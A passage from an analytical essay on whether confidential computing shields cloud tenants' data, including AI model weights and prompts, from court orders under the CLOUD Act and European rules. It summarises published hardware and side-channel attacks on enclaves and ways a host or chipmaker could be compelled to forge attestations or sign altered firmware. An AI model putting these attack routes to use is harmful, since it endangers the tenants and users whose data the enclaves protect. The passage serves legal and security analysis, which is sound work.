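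The Act does not define "possession, custody, or control", so Hemmings and colleagues looked at how courts had interpreted the same words in the federal rules on evidence. Some courts ask whether the recipient has a legal right to the data, and others whether it can get the data in practice. Hemmings and colleagues treat these as two scales, legal control and day-to-day control. A high score on either is usually enough for a court to order production, and a moderate score on both may be enough.

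A company can control data that belongs to someone else. If a British firm hires an American one to handle its personnel records, the American firm works with those records routinely, and a court could make it produce them. If the contract merely allows the American firm to open a British database, and it has never done so, a court is far less likely to find control. In 2019, a federal court in Alaska held that a contractor running a database for the state had possession and custody of it. The Department of Justice likewise says that ownership does not determine control. It cites the official commentary on the Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime, under which a person controls remotely stored data if they can "freely control production" of it.

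Under this test, a host plainly possesses the encrypted files on its disks and would have to produce them. It has no legal right to the readable version and, if the keys are elsewhere, no practical way to get it, so it scores close to zero on both scales. This is an inference from cases about ordinary business records, and a court might reason differently about encryption. Still, the host has a better argument than Microsoft had in the Irish case, because Microsoft could read the data and objected to retrieving it from abroad.

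Other countries have similar rules. The Budapest Convention requires each of its more than 60 parties to have the power to order people in its territory to submit data in their "possession or control". Belgium claims power over more companies than the United States does. Hemmings and colleagues describe cases in which Belgian authorities compelled Yahoo! and Skype to produce data because they offered services in Belgium, whether or not they had an office there. The CLOUD Act also applies to foreign providers with enough business in the United States, so a tenant that moves to a European cloud company may still have a host that American courts can order to produce data. A host without the keys has the same technical ability to comply whichever country issues the order.

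The cloud operator can hand over the tenant's protected data only as ciphertext, but it has readable records of who the tenant is, how the tenant pays, when its machines ran and how much computing they used. Section 2713 covers these records too, and investigators can often get them with less than a warrant. An order could therefore reveal that a developer trained a very large model in March, but not the model itself.

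### Whether the host has to decrypt

The Department of Justice calls the CLOUD Act "encryption neutral". By this it means that the Act gives American investigators no new power to compel providers to decrypt data, but does not stop providers from helping or other countries from passing their own decryption laws.

This is narrower than a promise that no host will ever have to decrypt anything, and it does not limit powers that existed before 2018. It also matters most to a host without the key. A host that decrypts a tenant's files in the ordinary course of business already has the readable version, and on the reasoning of the personnel-records example, a court could order the host to produce it without any new power to compel decryption.

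If the host has no key, the statute leaves the encryption in place. A government would then need another law that could compel the host to alter its machines or software, and the host would have to be technically able to comply.

### Keys in the host's own KMS

Many tenants use what cloud companies call customer-managed keys. The tenant creates a key, decides who may use it and can disable it, but the key is stored in the host's key management service (KMS). Pattern Labs and Anthropic warned that the host, which runs the service, might be able to bypass the tenant's policy.

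The cases that Hemmings and colleagues collect support both sides on whether the host controls a key of this kind. The host could compare itself to the firm that was allowed to open a client's database and never did. Prosecutors could answer with a 1959 decision involving First National City Bank, in which the court held that a bank officer who could have branch records sent to head office for any corporate purpose had enough control to send them when the government asked. If the host's engineers can make the KMS decrypt a file, prosecutors could say that the engineers have the same kind of power. The host's strongest reply would be that it built the KMS so that its engineers can't do this. A tenant can do little to check that claim and would be unwise to rely on a court accepting it.

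An order might also demand the key itself. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, warns in an annex to its guidance on sending personal data abroad that an obligation to hand over data may extend to the keys that make it intelligible (English copy on gdpr.pl, *Zalacznik 2 Przyklady srodkow uzupelniajacych*).

According to ANSSI, "bring your own key" schemes, in which the tenant generates the key and uploads it, still require the tenant to trust the host, which uses the key on the tenant's behalf. One remedy would be a third party's hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device for storing keys, that checks attestation itself. ANSSI found no such product on the market in October 2025. That leaves a key management service (KMS) run by the tenant or a separate company, but then a failure of the host, the KMS or the link between them stops the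 whole system.

| Location of the keys | What the host has | Likely result of an order to the host |
|---|---|---|
| The host creates and manages them | Encrypted files and usable keys | Readable data |
| The tenant manages them in the host's KMS, or uploads its own | Encrypted files and the system that holds the keys | Uncertain |
| The tenant's own KMS releases them only to approved enclaves | Encrypted files and encrypted memory | Ciphertext and account records |

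Even the arrangement in the last row protects only data that stays inside it. ANSSI observes that cloud customers rarely use virtual machines alone. They also buy the host's databases, login systems and monitoring tools, some of which run software inside the tenant's virtual machine. If the hospital analyses its records in an enclave but saves the results unencrypted to the host's ordinary database, the host can read those results and would have to produce them. ANSSI is equally wary of ready-made "confidential services" that the host operates for many customers, because a customer cannot meaningfully attest them.

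### What Microsoft and AWS say

Cloud companies advertise their inability to read customers' data. In 2021, Russinovich and colleagues listed subpoenas among tenants' fears and wrote that tenants increasingly expect "technical enforcement, rather than just business policies". Microsoft's lawyers now make the same case to customers worried about American law. Microsoft's *The CLOUD Act* says that confidential computing on Azure, its cloud platform, leaves the company "incapable of accessing data without customer assistance and consent".

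That sentence describes the host's position accurately if the tenant has set up attestation and kept the keys out of Microsoft's control. It doesn't cover what happens when a court orders the customer to assist. The customer can then assist without having consented in any ordinary sense.

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, similarly says in *Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act* that it can respond to legal requests only where it has "the technical ability to do so". It gives the example of Nitro, the hardware and software that run its rented machines, which it designed so that its own operators cannot access customers' workloads. NCC Group, a security firm, has reviewed the design, and AWS has written the restrictions into its terms of service.

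Russinovich and colleagues, who work for a competitor, say Amazon's Nitro Enclaves have a weaker threat model than the Intel and AMD designs because the tenant still has to trust the hypervisor, which AWS supplies. AWS's claim that it cannot produce a tenant's data therefore depends on AWS's own components continuing to work as AWS says, whereas a tenant using AMD's technology can check a signature that traces back to AMD.

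Both companies also publish reassuring numbers:

- AWS reports that between 2020, when it began publishing the figure, and June 2025, it disclosed no content belonging to business or government customers and stored outside the United States to the US government.
- Microsoft reports that its disclosures of foreign business customers' content to US law enforcement amount to 0.008% of all the demands it receives, or fewer than one in 10,000.

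These figures suggest that cross-border seizure of business data is rare. They are not evidence that confidential computing prevented any disclosure, because neither company reports separate figures for tenants who use it. AWS credits a mix of legal protections, Justice Department policy and technical controls. Its figure also excludes data stored in the United States, where tenants are more exposed to American warrants.

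### How European authorities assess the protection

European authorities have considered whether organisations may entrust sensitive data to a cloud company that a foreign government can order to disclose it. For personal data, much of the law comes from *Schrems II*, a 2020 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice. Under that judgment, an organisation that sends personal data out of the EU may have to add safeguards if the destination's laws fall short of European standards. The Court did not specify the safeguards, so the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) issued recommendations. According to DataGuidance, it adopted the first version in November 2020 and the final one in June 2021.

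Mondaq's *EDPB releases recommendations for supplementary measures for transfers of personal data* reports the Board's view that contracts and internal procedures will usually be insufficient alone, and that in most cases only technical measures will do. This favours encryption with keys that the host cannot get. But the Board also listed situations for which "no effective measures could be found", as the National Law Review quotes it. One of them, Use Case 6, is a transfer to a cloud provider that needs "access to data in the clear".

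Ordinary cloud computing fits Use Case 6, but an enclave arguably doesn't, because the host cannot access the data that its chip decrypts. A tenant relying on this argument would have to show that the host could not read the data or obtain the keys, and the Board's warning about keys makes the location of the KMS important again. The argument seems sound for a well-built system, but Use Case 6 doesn't assure tenants that a regulator will accept it.

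Article 32 of the EU's Data Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 7 (Art. 32)*, covers non-personal data, which could include model weights. It requires cloud companies to take "all adequate technical, organisational and legal measures" against foreign government access that would conflict with European or national law. Confidential computing is an obvious candidate for a technical measure. But the Act doesn't prohibit transfers abroad as such and should not hinder legitimate cooperation between police forces, according to *International governmental access to data* by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

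Governments set stricter conditions for their own data, and they differ on whether the provider's nationality matters. Orrick's *Data Localization and the Sovereign Cloud* (2026) explains that German federal agencies must use clouds that meet the C5 criteria, which require limits on state access and openness about government requests and where processing happens. The criteria do not exclude non-European companies.

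France sets stricter conditions through SecNumCloud, ANSSI's qualification scheme for cloud providers. Section 19.6 of its rules, on protection from non-European law, deals largely with the provider itself. It requires a head office in the EU and limits how much of the company non-European shareholders may own. The aim is to keep the provider outside the power of foreign courts. In *Cloud*, CNIL, the French data protection authority, calls such conditions "immunity" criteria and asks for an optional version of them in a European certification scheme. CNIL also describes a French law of May 2024 that requires cloud services handling especially sensitive state data to prevent foreign authorities from gaining access that European law does not authorise.

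ANSSI's position paper of October 2025 says that confidential computing is "not sufficient on its own" to meet section 19.6. This is partly because the section includes a test of nationality, which an American cloud company fails however good its enclaves are, because its head office is still in the United States. The finding shows that France will not accept an inability to read the data as a substitute for being outside a foreign court's reach. It does not, on its own, show that an American warrant would produce readable data.

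ANSSI's warning against relying on the technology when the provider is hostile is a stronger objection to the argument about the host. A company would be hostile in this sense if it were under orders to attack its tenant's enclave, but not if it only searched its disks and handed over what it found. The host's inability to read the tenant's data is therefore only as reliable as the chips and the limits on what a court can make the host do.

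### The constitutional argument against compelling a host

The US Constitution may supply some of those limits. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), a student note in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, considers proposals that would make cloud companies report on customers who train large AI models. A draft rule from the US Department of Commerce in January 2024 would have required reports on foreign customers whose models might help in cyberattacks. A company can use its own records to report how much computing a customer used, but judging what a model can do might require looking inside encrypted training runs. Lu thinks this may be impossible unless the companies build new decryption tools or backdoors.

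Lu's first argument, on behalf of customers, relies on the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. It restricts the government and does not ordinarily apply to a company that searches its own systems, so several appeals courts have allowed companies to scan voluntarily for images of child abuse and report what they find. But a company that searches mainly to help the government can become the government's agent. Lu argues that this could happen if a law made cloud companies inspect their customers' models, since the companies show no sign of doing so for their own reasons.

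The customer must also have had a reasonable expectation of privacy. Lu compares encryption to a lock on a container and notes that a customer who turns on confidential computing has deliberately concealed the data. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court protected location records that phones generate automatically, even though a phone company held them. Lu reasons that the case for protecting deliberately concealed data should be stronger.

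The companies themselves could appeal to the First Amendment, which also protects people from being forced to speak. Courts have treated some computer code as speech. Lu argues that a cloud company's encryption also expresses its public commitment to privacy, and that an order to write a backdoor would force it to express the opposite. The government would then have to show that its demand was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Lu thinks a demand for a backdoor into every customer's data would probably fail this test, since few customers are training dangerous models and those who are could add their own encryption.

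Several of these steps are contestable, as Lu acknowledges:

- Courts have reached no consensus on whether people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in data they store in the cloud. The legal scholar Orin Kerr has argued that encryption cannot create one, because it resembles writing in code or a foreign language, which the Fourth Amendment did not historically protect.
- Under the third-party doctrine, people lose protection for information they voluntarily give to a company. Lu expects this to expose usage records but not encrypted content.
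- Some courts have held that customers gave up their privacy by accepting a provider's terms of service, and others have disagreed.
- Courts distinguish code that expresses ideas from code that merely does a job, and a decryption tool looks much like the latter. The best-known ruling that code is speech, from the Ninth Circuit in 1999, was later withdrawn.
- The closest precedent ended without an answer. In 2016 the FBI obtained an order for Apple to write software that would bypass the security of an attacker's iPhone, but it got into the phone another way before the courts had resolved Apple's objections.

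More fundamentally, Lu's argument concerns broad monitoring. The Fourth Amendment permits searches under a valid warrant, and prosecutors who want the records of three named patients would ask for one. Lu also contrasts a general backdoor with a narrow order to unlock a single phone, which is more likely to survive a First Amendment challenge. The Constitution therefore helps a host least against a targeted criminal order, the kind a host is most likely to receive. It offers no protection against an order from another country.

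### The authorities turn to the tenant

If the host can produce only ciphertext, investigators have to approach someone who can decrypt it, usually the tenant. The US Department of Justice has already advised prosecutors to seek a business's data from the business itself "if practical, and if doing so will not compromise the investigation". AWS says it makes every reasonable effort to redirect demands to the customer and tells the customer about them when the law allows.

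Confidential computing makes a difference in the exceptions to that policy. When prosecutors fear that a tenant would destroy evidence, intimidate witnesses or flee, they can go to the host and ask a judge for a protective order that forbids the host to tell the tenant. Department policy generally limits these orders to a year. If the host can read the data, the tenant may not learn of the search until long afterward. But if only the tenant can release the keys, a secret order to the host produces encrypted files, and investigators can't get the contents through the tenant's KMS without involving the tenant or breaking in.

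The change can also move a case to another country's courts. Suppose the hospital is in Lyon, does no business in the United States and rents machines from an American cloud company. Without an enclave, American prosecutors could serve a warrant on the cloud company and get the records without asking anyone in France. With an enclave, they would need to get the records from the hospital, and an American court probably has no power over it. They would have to ask the French authorities for help under a mutual legal assistance treaty. The French authorities would review the request by French standards, and the Department of Justice says this process can take many months.

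Even in a purely domestic case, the tenant gains from knowing about the demand. The hospital can ask a judge to narrow or cancel the order, or argue that medical confidentiality protects particular records. The host could have raised some of these objections, but it knows less about the data and has less reason to fight. This benefits the hospital, but the three patients may never learn about the order.

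When the tenant is the suspect, seeking the data from it gives it warning and time to delete the key. Investigators can have the cloud operator preserve the encrypted files, but those files are useless without the key. This hampers law enforcement, which is why a government might want powers over cloud operators that go beyond making them produce what they already have.

The tenant's legal position is also weaker than the host's in one respect. Hemmings and colleagues find that courts interpret "control" more broadly when the recipient of an order is a party to the case. They expect courts to do the same when the recipient is the target of an investigation, since parties and targets both have a motive to hide evidence. A tenant that owns the data, runs the KMS and writes the key-release policy has both legal and day-to-day control under any reading of the term. It can dispute whether the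 government is entitled to the records, but it cannot claim, as the host can, that it is unable to decrypt them.

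## What a compelled operator or chipmaker could still do

The host can truthfully tell a court that it has no means of decrypting the hospital's files, but the court might have more success if it ordered the host to find one. The host owns the building, maintains the machines and supplies some of the software that runs inside the hospital's enclave, so it could try several ways of getting at the files. A government could also send an order to the company that made the processor, which has powers of its own.

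### The cloud company's code inside the enclave

Attestation should let a tenant check everything that runs in its enclave. *A cloudy view on trust relationships of CVMs* (Eisoldt, Galanou and colleagues, 2025) examined whether the confidential virtual machines (CVMs) of Microsoft, AWS and Google allow this, assuming that the chips work as designed and that the tenant does not trust the cloud company. For each product, the paper examined whether the tenant can tell its own virtual machine from an impostor and reproduce the measurements in the attestation report, and which companies the tenant still has to trust. It left out AWS's Nitro Enclaves because Amazon both makes that hardware and runs the cloud.

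The tenant can reproduce a measurement only if it has the source code. Otherwise it can only compare the measurement with a value the cloud company publishes. A match confirms that the machine is running the company's software but doesn't show what that software does.

| Product | What the tenant can check | What the tenant must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure virtual machine (AMD) | The operating system, if it trusts the Microsoft software underneath | Closed-source firmware and a closed-source layer between the virtual machine and the chip, which stores one attestation report at start-up and reuses it |
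| Microsoft Azure containers (AMD) | The containers and the rules for running them | The closed-source virtual machine that enforces those rules |
| AWS virtual machine (AMD) | The firmware, which is open source | The operating system, which an AWS tool modifies before launch and the chip does not measure |
| Google virtual machine (AMD) | That the attestation report is fresh and comes directly from the chip | Closed-source firmware and an unmeasured operating system |
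| Google virtual machine (Intel) | That it has reached its own virtual machine, and what operating system is running if it trusts the firmware | The closed-source firmware that records those measurements |

None of the five products let the tenant verify everything, so the tenant had to trust the cloud company as well as AMD or Intel. Eisoldt and colleagues conclude that, strictly speaking, this makes the products superfluous. That conclusion is too harsh for a tenant worried about a dishonest technician, who usually could not change Google's official firmware, but it is more accurate for a tenant worried about an order addressed to Google.

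These products give the host some power to get new code approved, which a well-designed system would not. Suppose a court orders the cloud company to write firmware that copies the hospital's records to a place investigators can reach. The company installs it and publishes its measurement as the latest official value. If the hospital's key-release policy follows the official values, the KMS releases the key, and every signature is genuine. The hospital could insist on the older measurement, but cloud companies also update firmware for ordinary reasons, and a tenant that cannot read the source cannot tell a security fix from code that copies its records. On AWS, where the firmware is open, the order would have to target the operating system instead.

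Eisoldt and colleagues suggest several reasons why the cloud companies have kept this much control. They cite the CLOUD Act as a source of legal pressure but offer no evidence that it influenced any design, and the Act does not require a provider to keep the ability to decrypt. They argue more convincingly that many tenants lack the skills to supply their own firmware, and that some use enclaves mainly to keep secrets from business partners, with the cloud company as a neutral party.

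The companies have since become somewhat more open. An engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, who reviewed the same clouds in *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, found that Microsoft had published the source of its intermediate layer and Google had published its firmware as compiled files. But nobody outside Microsoft can confirm that the running copy matches the published source, and Google still keeps its firmware source secret. The engineer also points to configuration tables that Google's host software passes to a virtual machine at start-up. Google publishes no signed reference values for these tables, and the company Edgeless Systems has shown on an AMD server that malicious ones can expose encrypted memory.

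Some tenants also let a cloud company or chipmaker check attestation reports for them. *Annex C Threat Model* (2026), a draft from the American research organisation MITRE, is unusual in listing a "coerced" verification service among the adversaries. Such a service could approve evidence that it should reject. MITRE's remedy is to accept only evidence that traces directly to the chip. The tenant then no longer has to trust the verification service, but still has to judge firmware that it cannot read.

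### Physical attacks on encrypted memory

A tenant can avoid much of the cloud company's code by renting a whole machine. The French host OVH, for example, offers Intel's TDX without proprietary firmware in the chain of measurements, though OVH still owns the machine.

The Consortium says enclaves should resist basic physical attacks, including monitoring of the memory bus, the wiring between processor and memory. In autumn 2025, academics published three attacks that use a small circuit board placed between a server's memory and its slot. Battering RAM was the first of the three to affect AMD hardware. SecurityWeek reported that Intel and AMD both considered it outside their products' threat models.

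Intel (2025) attributes WireTap to researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, and Battering RAM to researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham. The WireTap team then extended its work to newer hardware in *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026). In *TDXRay*, Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) recovered users' questions to an AI model using only software on the host.

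| Attack | Hardware affected | Equipment cost | What the researchers obtained | Vendors' response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon servers with DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | Keys that sign attestation reports | Intel: out of scope |
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX on the same generation, and AMD SEV | Under €50 | Read and write access to SGX-protected memory, and sensitive data from AMD servers | Both: out of scope; Intel recommends an integrity-checking mode on newer chips |
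| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, on recent servers with DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from inside an AMD virtual machine | Both: out of scope; AMD plans no mitigation |
| TDXRay | Intel TDX on three generations of Xeon | None beyond the server | Users' prompts to language models | Intel: software inside the enclave can prevent it |

Chuang and colleagues note that earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. They built theirs for much less from second-hand parts, using tweezers and simple soldering irons. According to the Ritual engineer, WireTap took less than 45 minutes to produce a signing key and TEE.fail took about 15.

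Someone with a stolen attestation key can make an unprotected machine satisfy every condition of the release rule. Chuang and colleagues did this with a forged report that passed Intel's checks at the highest trust level. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation by presenting a different computer's report as their own. Even if a developer ran its KMS in another country, behind its own guards, the KMS would still send the data key for the weights to such a machine.

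Better protection for attestation keys would not be enough, because secrets can also be taken directly from running enclaves. Chuang and colleagues extracted a private key belonging to Secret, a blockchain network, from one such enclave and used it to obtain the master key that protects the whole network's data.

These attacks exploit a compromise that let enclaves grow large enough for cloud computing. Intel's earlier enclaves, for personal computers, varied the encryption on every write to memory, so the same value looked different each time. Chuang and colleagues explain that the server design gave up this variation to raise the limit on protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. The same value at the same address now always produces the same ciphertext, and an observer who sees the repetitions can begin to work out the values behind them. Intel's server design also dropped cryptographic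 protection against replaying old memory contents.

*TEE Anchor* (2026) adds that Intel discontinued the older design partly because of its performance, and treats a robust hardware fix as unrealistic for now. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no microcode update can change the encryption engine, so servers already in data centres will keep the weakness. Intel recommends an integrity-checking mode that helps against attacks, such as Battering RAM, that tamper with memory addresses. Fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors offer this mode, but Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists both as affected by the later attack.

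Physical security is the usual answer to attacks that require access to the machines. The Ritual engineer describes armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control at Google's data centres. These measures can stop a thief, but under a court order the host's own staff would do the work, and the guards would let them in. KU Leuven names maintenance staff and large-scale government surveillance as possible routes to the necessary access.

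A physical attack would still be awkward for the host. Someone has to obtain the equipment and install it on the right machine, which the Ritual engineer calls "loud" because so many people would know about it. Fitting the board presumably means shutting the server down, which erases the enclave's memory, so investigators would have to prepare a machine and wait for the tenant to use it. Such an order would be closer to a wiretap than to a demand for stored files.

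### Reading prompts with software alone

Hornetz and colleagues removed most of these obstacles for the prompts users send to language models. Before a model can process a prompt, a program called a tokenizer converts the text into numbers by looking up pieces of words in a table. The host cannot read the encrypted table, but it shares parts of the processor with the virtual machine and can observe which parts of memory the tokenizer accesses. Hornetz and colleagues reconstructed prompts from a single recording of these accesses, with average similarity scores of 91.5% for Llama 3.2 and 94.2% for Gemma 3.

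Confidential GPUs do not prevent this attack, because the tokenizer normally runs on the CPU. The host doesn't need the tenant's cooperation or any change to the tenant's software. This is probably the most practical of the four attacks for a host under orders, because the host already controls the hypervisor and an engineer could run the attack remotely. However, Hornetz and colleagues tested it only on Intel's TDX, and it recovered users' text, not model weights. They also extracted an encryption key from a program with a well-known weakness, so other programs whose memory use depends on secret data may be exposed too.

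Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) replies that software inside the enclave can prevent the attack if programmers follow Intel's guidance. Hornetz and colleagues support this with a tokenizer they built that accesses memory in the same pattern whatever the user types, with a slowdown they consider acceptable. *OTRO* (2026) develops a related defence. The attack also causes unusual memory faults and cache misses, which a monitor inside the virtual machine could detect. Hornetz and colleagues warned Anthropic, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI in November 2025.

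Intel leaves it to developers to keep their programs from leaking information through how they use memory. A developer can protect its tokenizer, but it must also find every other component that leaks this way. Users of the service have to hope that the developer has done so or that someone has inspected the code.

### Proving where a machine stands

Many users of enclaves have responded to the physical attacks by asking for proof that a machine is in a reputable data centre. In *Proof of Cloud*, Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) point out that attestation certifies what is running but not where, so a server in a garage can produce the same report as one in Google's data centre. Their design adds a second signature from the server's security chip, which the cloud company has certified. The tenant can then confirm that its enclave is on a machine the cloud company vouches for.

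Other proposals reach the same goal by different means:

- Rezabek, Passerat-Palmbach and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies*, suggest that cloud companies publish the identifiers of their processors, which tenants could compare with those in attestation reports.
- Intel has specified a Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which a host signs a statement about the processors it controls. According to the Ritual engineer, Intel has not yet released the tools.
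- An alliance also called Proof of Cloud sends human witnesses to confirm which provider has a particular machine. It has not yet deployed its planned cryptographic checks or continuous monitoring.

These proofs would stop a stranger from using a stolen attestation key to pose as a cloud server. They would do little about a compelled host, because its machine is in the named data centre and the host signs the proof itself. They could still help a tenant confirm which company has the machine, and so which courts can give that company orders. One version of the design by Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, for tenants who rent a whole machine, also measures the hypervisor. A host that altered its hypervisor to spy on memory use would produce a different measurement, unless a court also made the host certify a false security chip.

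Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues treat the data centre as a "disinterested" third party because they assume the host would lose more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain from an attack. The Ritual engineer quotes a similar argument from Dionna Glaze, who worked on Google's confidential computing. Glaze thinks the technology is for "making compelled disclosure of customer data technically too expensive," and that removing the host from the list of trusted parties is the wrong goal. In her view, no sensible company would order staff to steal from customers, because one whistleblower could destroy the business.

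This is a good reason to expect hosts not to attack their customers on their own initiative. Under a court order, however, the host would be avoiding penalties rather than seeking a profit, and a secrecy order might keep its other customers from finding out. Expense still matters, since it discourages investigators from asking and gives the host grounds to object that the order is too burdensome. How much it matters depends on the case. A government might not spend months on one patient's records but might do so for the weights of a leading AI model.

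### Orders to the chipmaker

Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes enclaves as separating who runs the chip, who secures it and who controls the data. The separation protects the tenant from the first two only if nobody can command both. In 2023 the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, an industry body for cloud software, published a guest post by Elastisys, a European cloud company, which argues that American authorities can. The argument runs as follows:

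1. A tenant has to trust whatever hardware and root certificate stand behind an attestation.
2. On AWS's Nitro system these belong to AWS. On Azure's AMD machines they belong to AMD, which is based in California.
3. American authorities can order American companies to help them and to keep quiet about it.
4. Companies find such orders hard to refuse. Elastisys cites Lavabit, an encrypted email service that closed in 2013 after the US government demanded its encryption keys, and Apple's dispute with the FBI.
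5. A tenant that relies on AWS or AMD is therefore counting on an American company to break American law.

The argument is strongest for Nitro, where the same company hosts the data and makes the hardware, so one order covers both. For AMD, the argument doesn't identify what an order could require the company to supply, since AMD has none of the hospital's data and no access to Microsoft's data centres.

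The most useful thing a government could demand would be a false identity for a machine. Intel's certificate service certifies the keys that processors use to sign attestation reports, so Intel could in principle certify a key that investigators had generated on an ordinary computer. AMD may not need to certify anything new. Eisoldt and colleagues explain that AWS's AMD machines sign reports with a key derived from a seed that AMD's own key service maintains, so AMD could presumably derive the same key. In either case, a KMS would accept the signature as valid and send the data key to the government's computer. A key stolen with TEE.fail would have the same effect, but that attack requires soldering.

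The chipmaker could also sign altered firmware. Intel signs the TDX Module, the software that controls access to protected virtual machines, and a malicious version could give the host access to them. AMD signs microcode, the low-level instructions that govern its processors. Google researchers found a flaw in how AMD chips checked those signatures, and according to Unmitigated Risk's *What Is Confidential Computing, What It Isn't*, someone who exploited it could load microcode that subverted SEV-SNP. AMD could sign such microcode without exploiting a flaw because it has the genuine signing key. An altered TDX Module would at least produce a new measurement in the attestation report, so a tenant that accepts only known versions would reject it, unless Intel had also helped to forge the report.

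A chipmaker can supply only part of what is needed to read a tenant's data. Intel says it does not know one of the secrets from which an SGX processor derives its sealing keys, so it could not unseal a disk by itself. More importantly, a forged identity is useless until someone directs the tenant's traffic to the false machine, and the data key is useless without the encrypted files. Only the host is well placed to redirect the traffic and supply the files. The Ritual engineer likewise says that an order to either the host or the chipmaker would not be enough alone, but that orders to both would defeat the whole system.

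This weakens Elastisys's conclusion but supports its advice to choose a provider in one's own jurisdiction (Elastisys sells this kind of hosting). A European host that uses AMD processors still depends on AMD. American authorities could command AMD, but they would also need cooperation from the European host, which is outside their control.

No government is publicly known to have ordered a chipmaker to forge an attestation or sign malicious firmware. Elastisys cites a similar precedent for each demand. Lavabit was ordered to hand over keys, and Apple was ordered to provide specially signed software. But both companies had a direct relationship with the person under investigation, and the courts never settled whether Apple had to comply. A chipmaker could argue that it is further removed from the case, and that a forged identity would endanger every customer who relies on its signature.

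The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that none exist, because an order might require secrecy. The Ritual engineer suggests that a national security letter, an FBI demand for records that can include a gag order, could force a chipmaker to disclose its keys, but calls the idea speculative. The idea is also legally doubtful, because the statute covering communications companies limits these letters to subscriber and billing records. American authorities would probably need a court order or a broader surveillance power to get the keys.

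Most threat models assume that the chipmaker is honest. MITRE lists coerced verification services as a threat but assumes that nobody has compromised the keys that sign attestations and microcode. *Lessons Learned from Blockchain Applications of Trusted Execution Environments* (2022) considers it safe to assume that manufacturers would not launch indiscriminate attacks on their own products, but acknowledges that some risk remains. A court order would more likely target one customer, and the chipmaker's commercial interest in protecting everyone else is a weaker safeguard against that.

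### How far the tenant's protection goes

A host that only searches its disks and hands over what it finds still cannot read the data if the tenant has kept the keys out of its control. To exploit any of these weaknesses, the host would have to write new software, open a server or spy on a running program. The tenant is therefore well protected against disclosure by the host under routine criminal warrants.

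If a court can order the host to attack its customer, confidential computing makes the attack harder but does not guarantee that it will fail. Prompts to a language model may be the easiest target, because the host can recover them with software alone if the developer has not protected the tokenizer. Stealing model weights probably requires altered firmware or a physical attack, but the host would gain more, because one data key decrypts the whole file. The tenant can make both attacks harder by pinning firmware versions, restricting keys to particular processors and watching for signs of interference, but it cannot stop the host from tampering with a machine whose processor the tenant has approved.

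A tenant should not rely on the hardware for protection against a state that can compel both the host and the chipmaker. For tenants of the largest clouds, that state is most obviously the United States, because AWS, Microsoft, Google, Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American companies. The Ritual engineer recommends that anyone facing this threat divide the data among operators in different jurisdictions and use multi-party computation, which lets several computers work on a secret without any of them holding all of it. Copying all the data to more operators would increase the risk, because a government could take it from any one of them.

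A government would usually have little reason to go to such lengths against a tenant that it could simply order to decrypt the data.

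## When the order is served on the owner

A government that wants a developer's weights or a hospital's records can address its order to the owner and avoid having to attack an enclave at all. The argument that confidential computing gives the owner no technical protection from such an order runs as follows:

1. An enclave shuts out only parties that the key-release policy does not admit.
2. The owner writes that policy and approves the code.
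3. An order can direct the owner to use powers it already has.
4. Therefore the enclave does not stand in the way.

### Objections to the premises

A developer can decrypt its model's weights even when its engineers cannot read the memory of the enclave running the model. The hardware makes no exception for the owner, so when debugging is off and nobody can log in remotely, that memory is as closed to the engineers as it is to the host's technicians. But the developer also has the encrypted weights file and sets the policy on which other programs can get the key, so its engineers can use another program to decrypt the file. If a court ordered the developer to produce a secret that never leaves one enclave, such as the temporary private key that the loader generates at start-up, it could no more comply than the host could. Weights could be in the same position only if the developer had trained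 the model inside an enclave and kept no means of decrypting the result.

Some owners share control of the policy. NVIDIA's reference architecture lets a separate company act as key-release authority, and under OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest the model's developer and a custodian must both sign the list of accepted measurements. The developer could then tell a court that it cannot approve a program alone. Whether that helps depends on the contract. If the custodian has to follow the developer's instructions, a court can order the developer to give them, and the cases that Hemmings and colleagues collected suggest that a legal right to obtain data counts as control over it. The government could also serve a second order on the custodian. The developer has a stronger argument if the custodian is free to refuse and is beyond the court's reach, but in that case the developer has deliberately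 given up some of its own access.

Dividing the power among employees helps less, because the order binds the company. Even if three managers must approve each policy change, the company can instruct all three and replace anyone who resigns.

The owner can also argue that the order is unlawful. An American suspect who refuses to reveal a password can sometimes rely on the Fifth Amendment, which protects people from having to incriminate themselves. The Supreme Court held in *Hale v. Henkel* (1906) that corporations have no such right, so a company that develops AI could not use this defence. It could still argue that no statute authorises the demand, or that the demand is too broad. Those arguments are about the government's powers, and they would be just as strong if the developer kept its weights on an unencrypted disk.

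Finally, an owner might defy a valid order and accept the penalty. Its directors would face that choice with or without enclaves. A host without the keys, by contrast, could not produce the readable data even if its directors wanted to.

### Two orders for one set of weights

Suppose a developer has trained a trillion-parameter model and stores each parameter as two bytes, so the weights fill two terabytes. It keeps them encrypted on a rented cluster, runs its KMS in its own offices and approves programs by exact measurement. Its loader has no export command. A readable copy from training remains on the developer's internal storage. A court with jurisdiction over both the developer and the cloud operator issues a valid order for the weights.

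If the order goes to the host, one storage engineer can copy the encrypted file the same day, but investigators cannot read it. To give them readable data, the host would have to attack its customer by altering firmware or fitting a circuit board to a server's memory. Either attack needs specialists, could take weeks and might fail, and the host could dispute whether the court can demand it.

If the order goes to the developer, it has three ways to comply.

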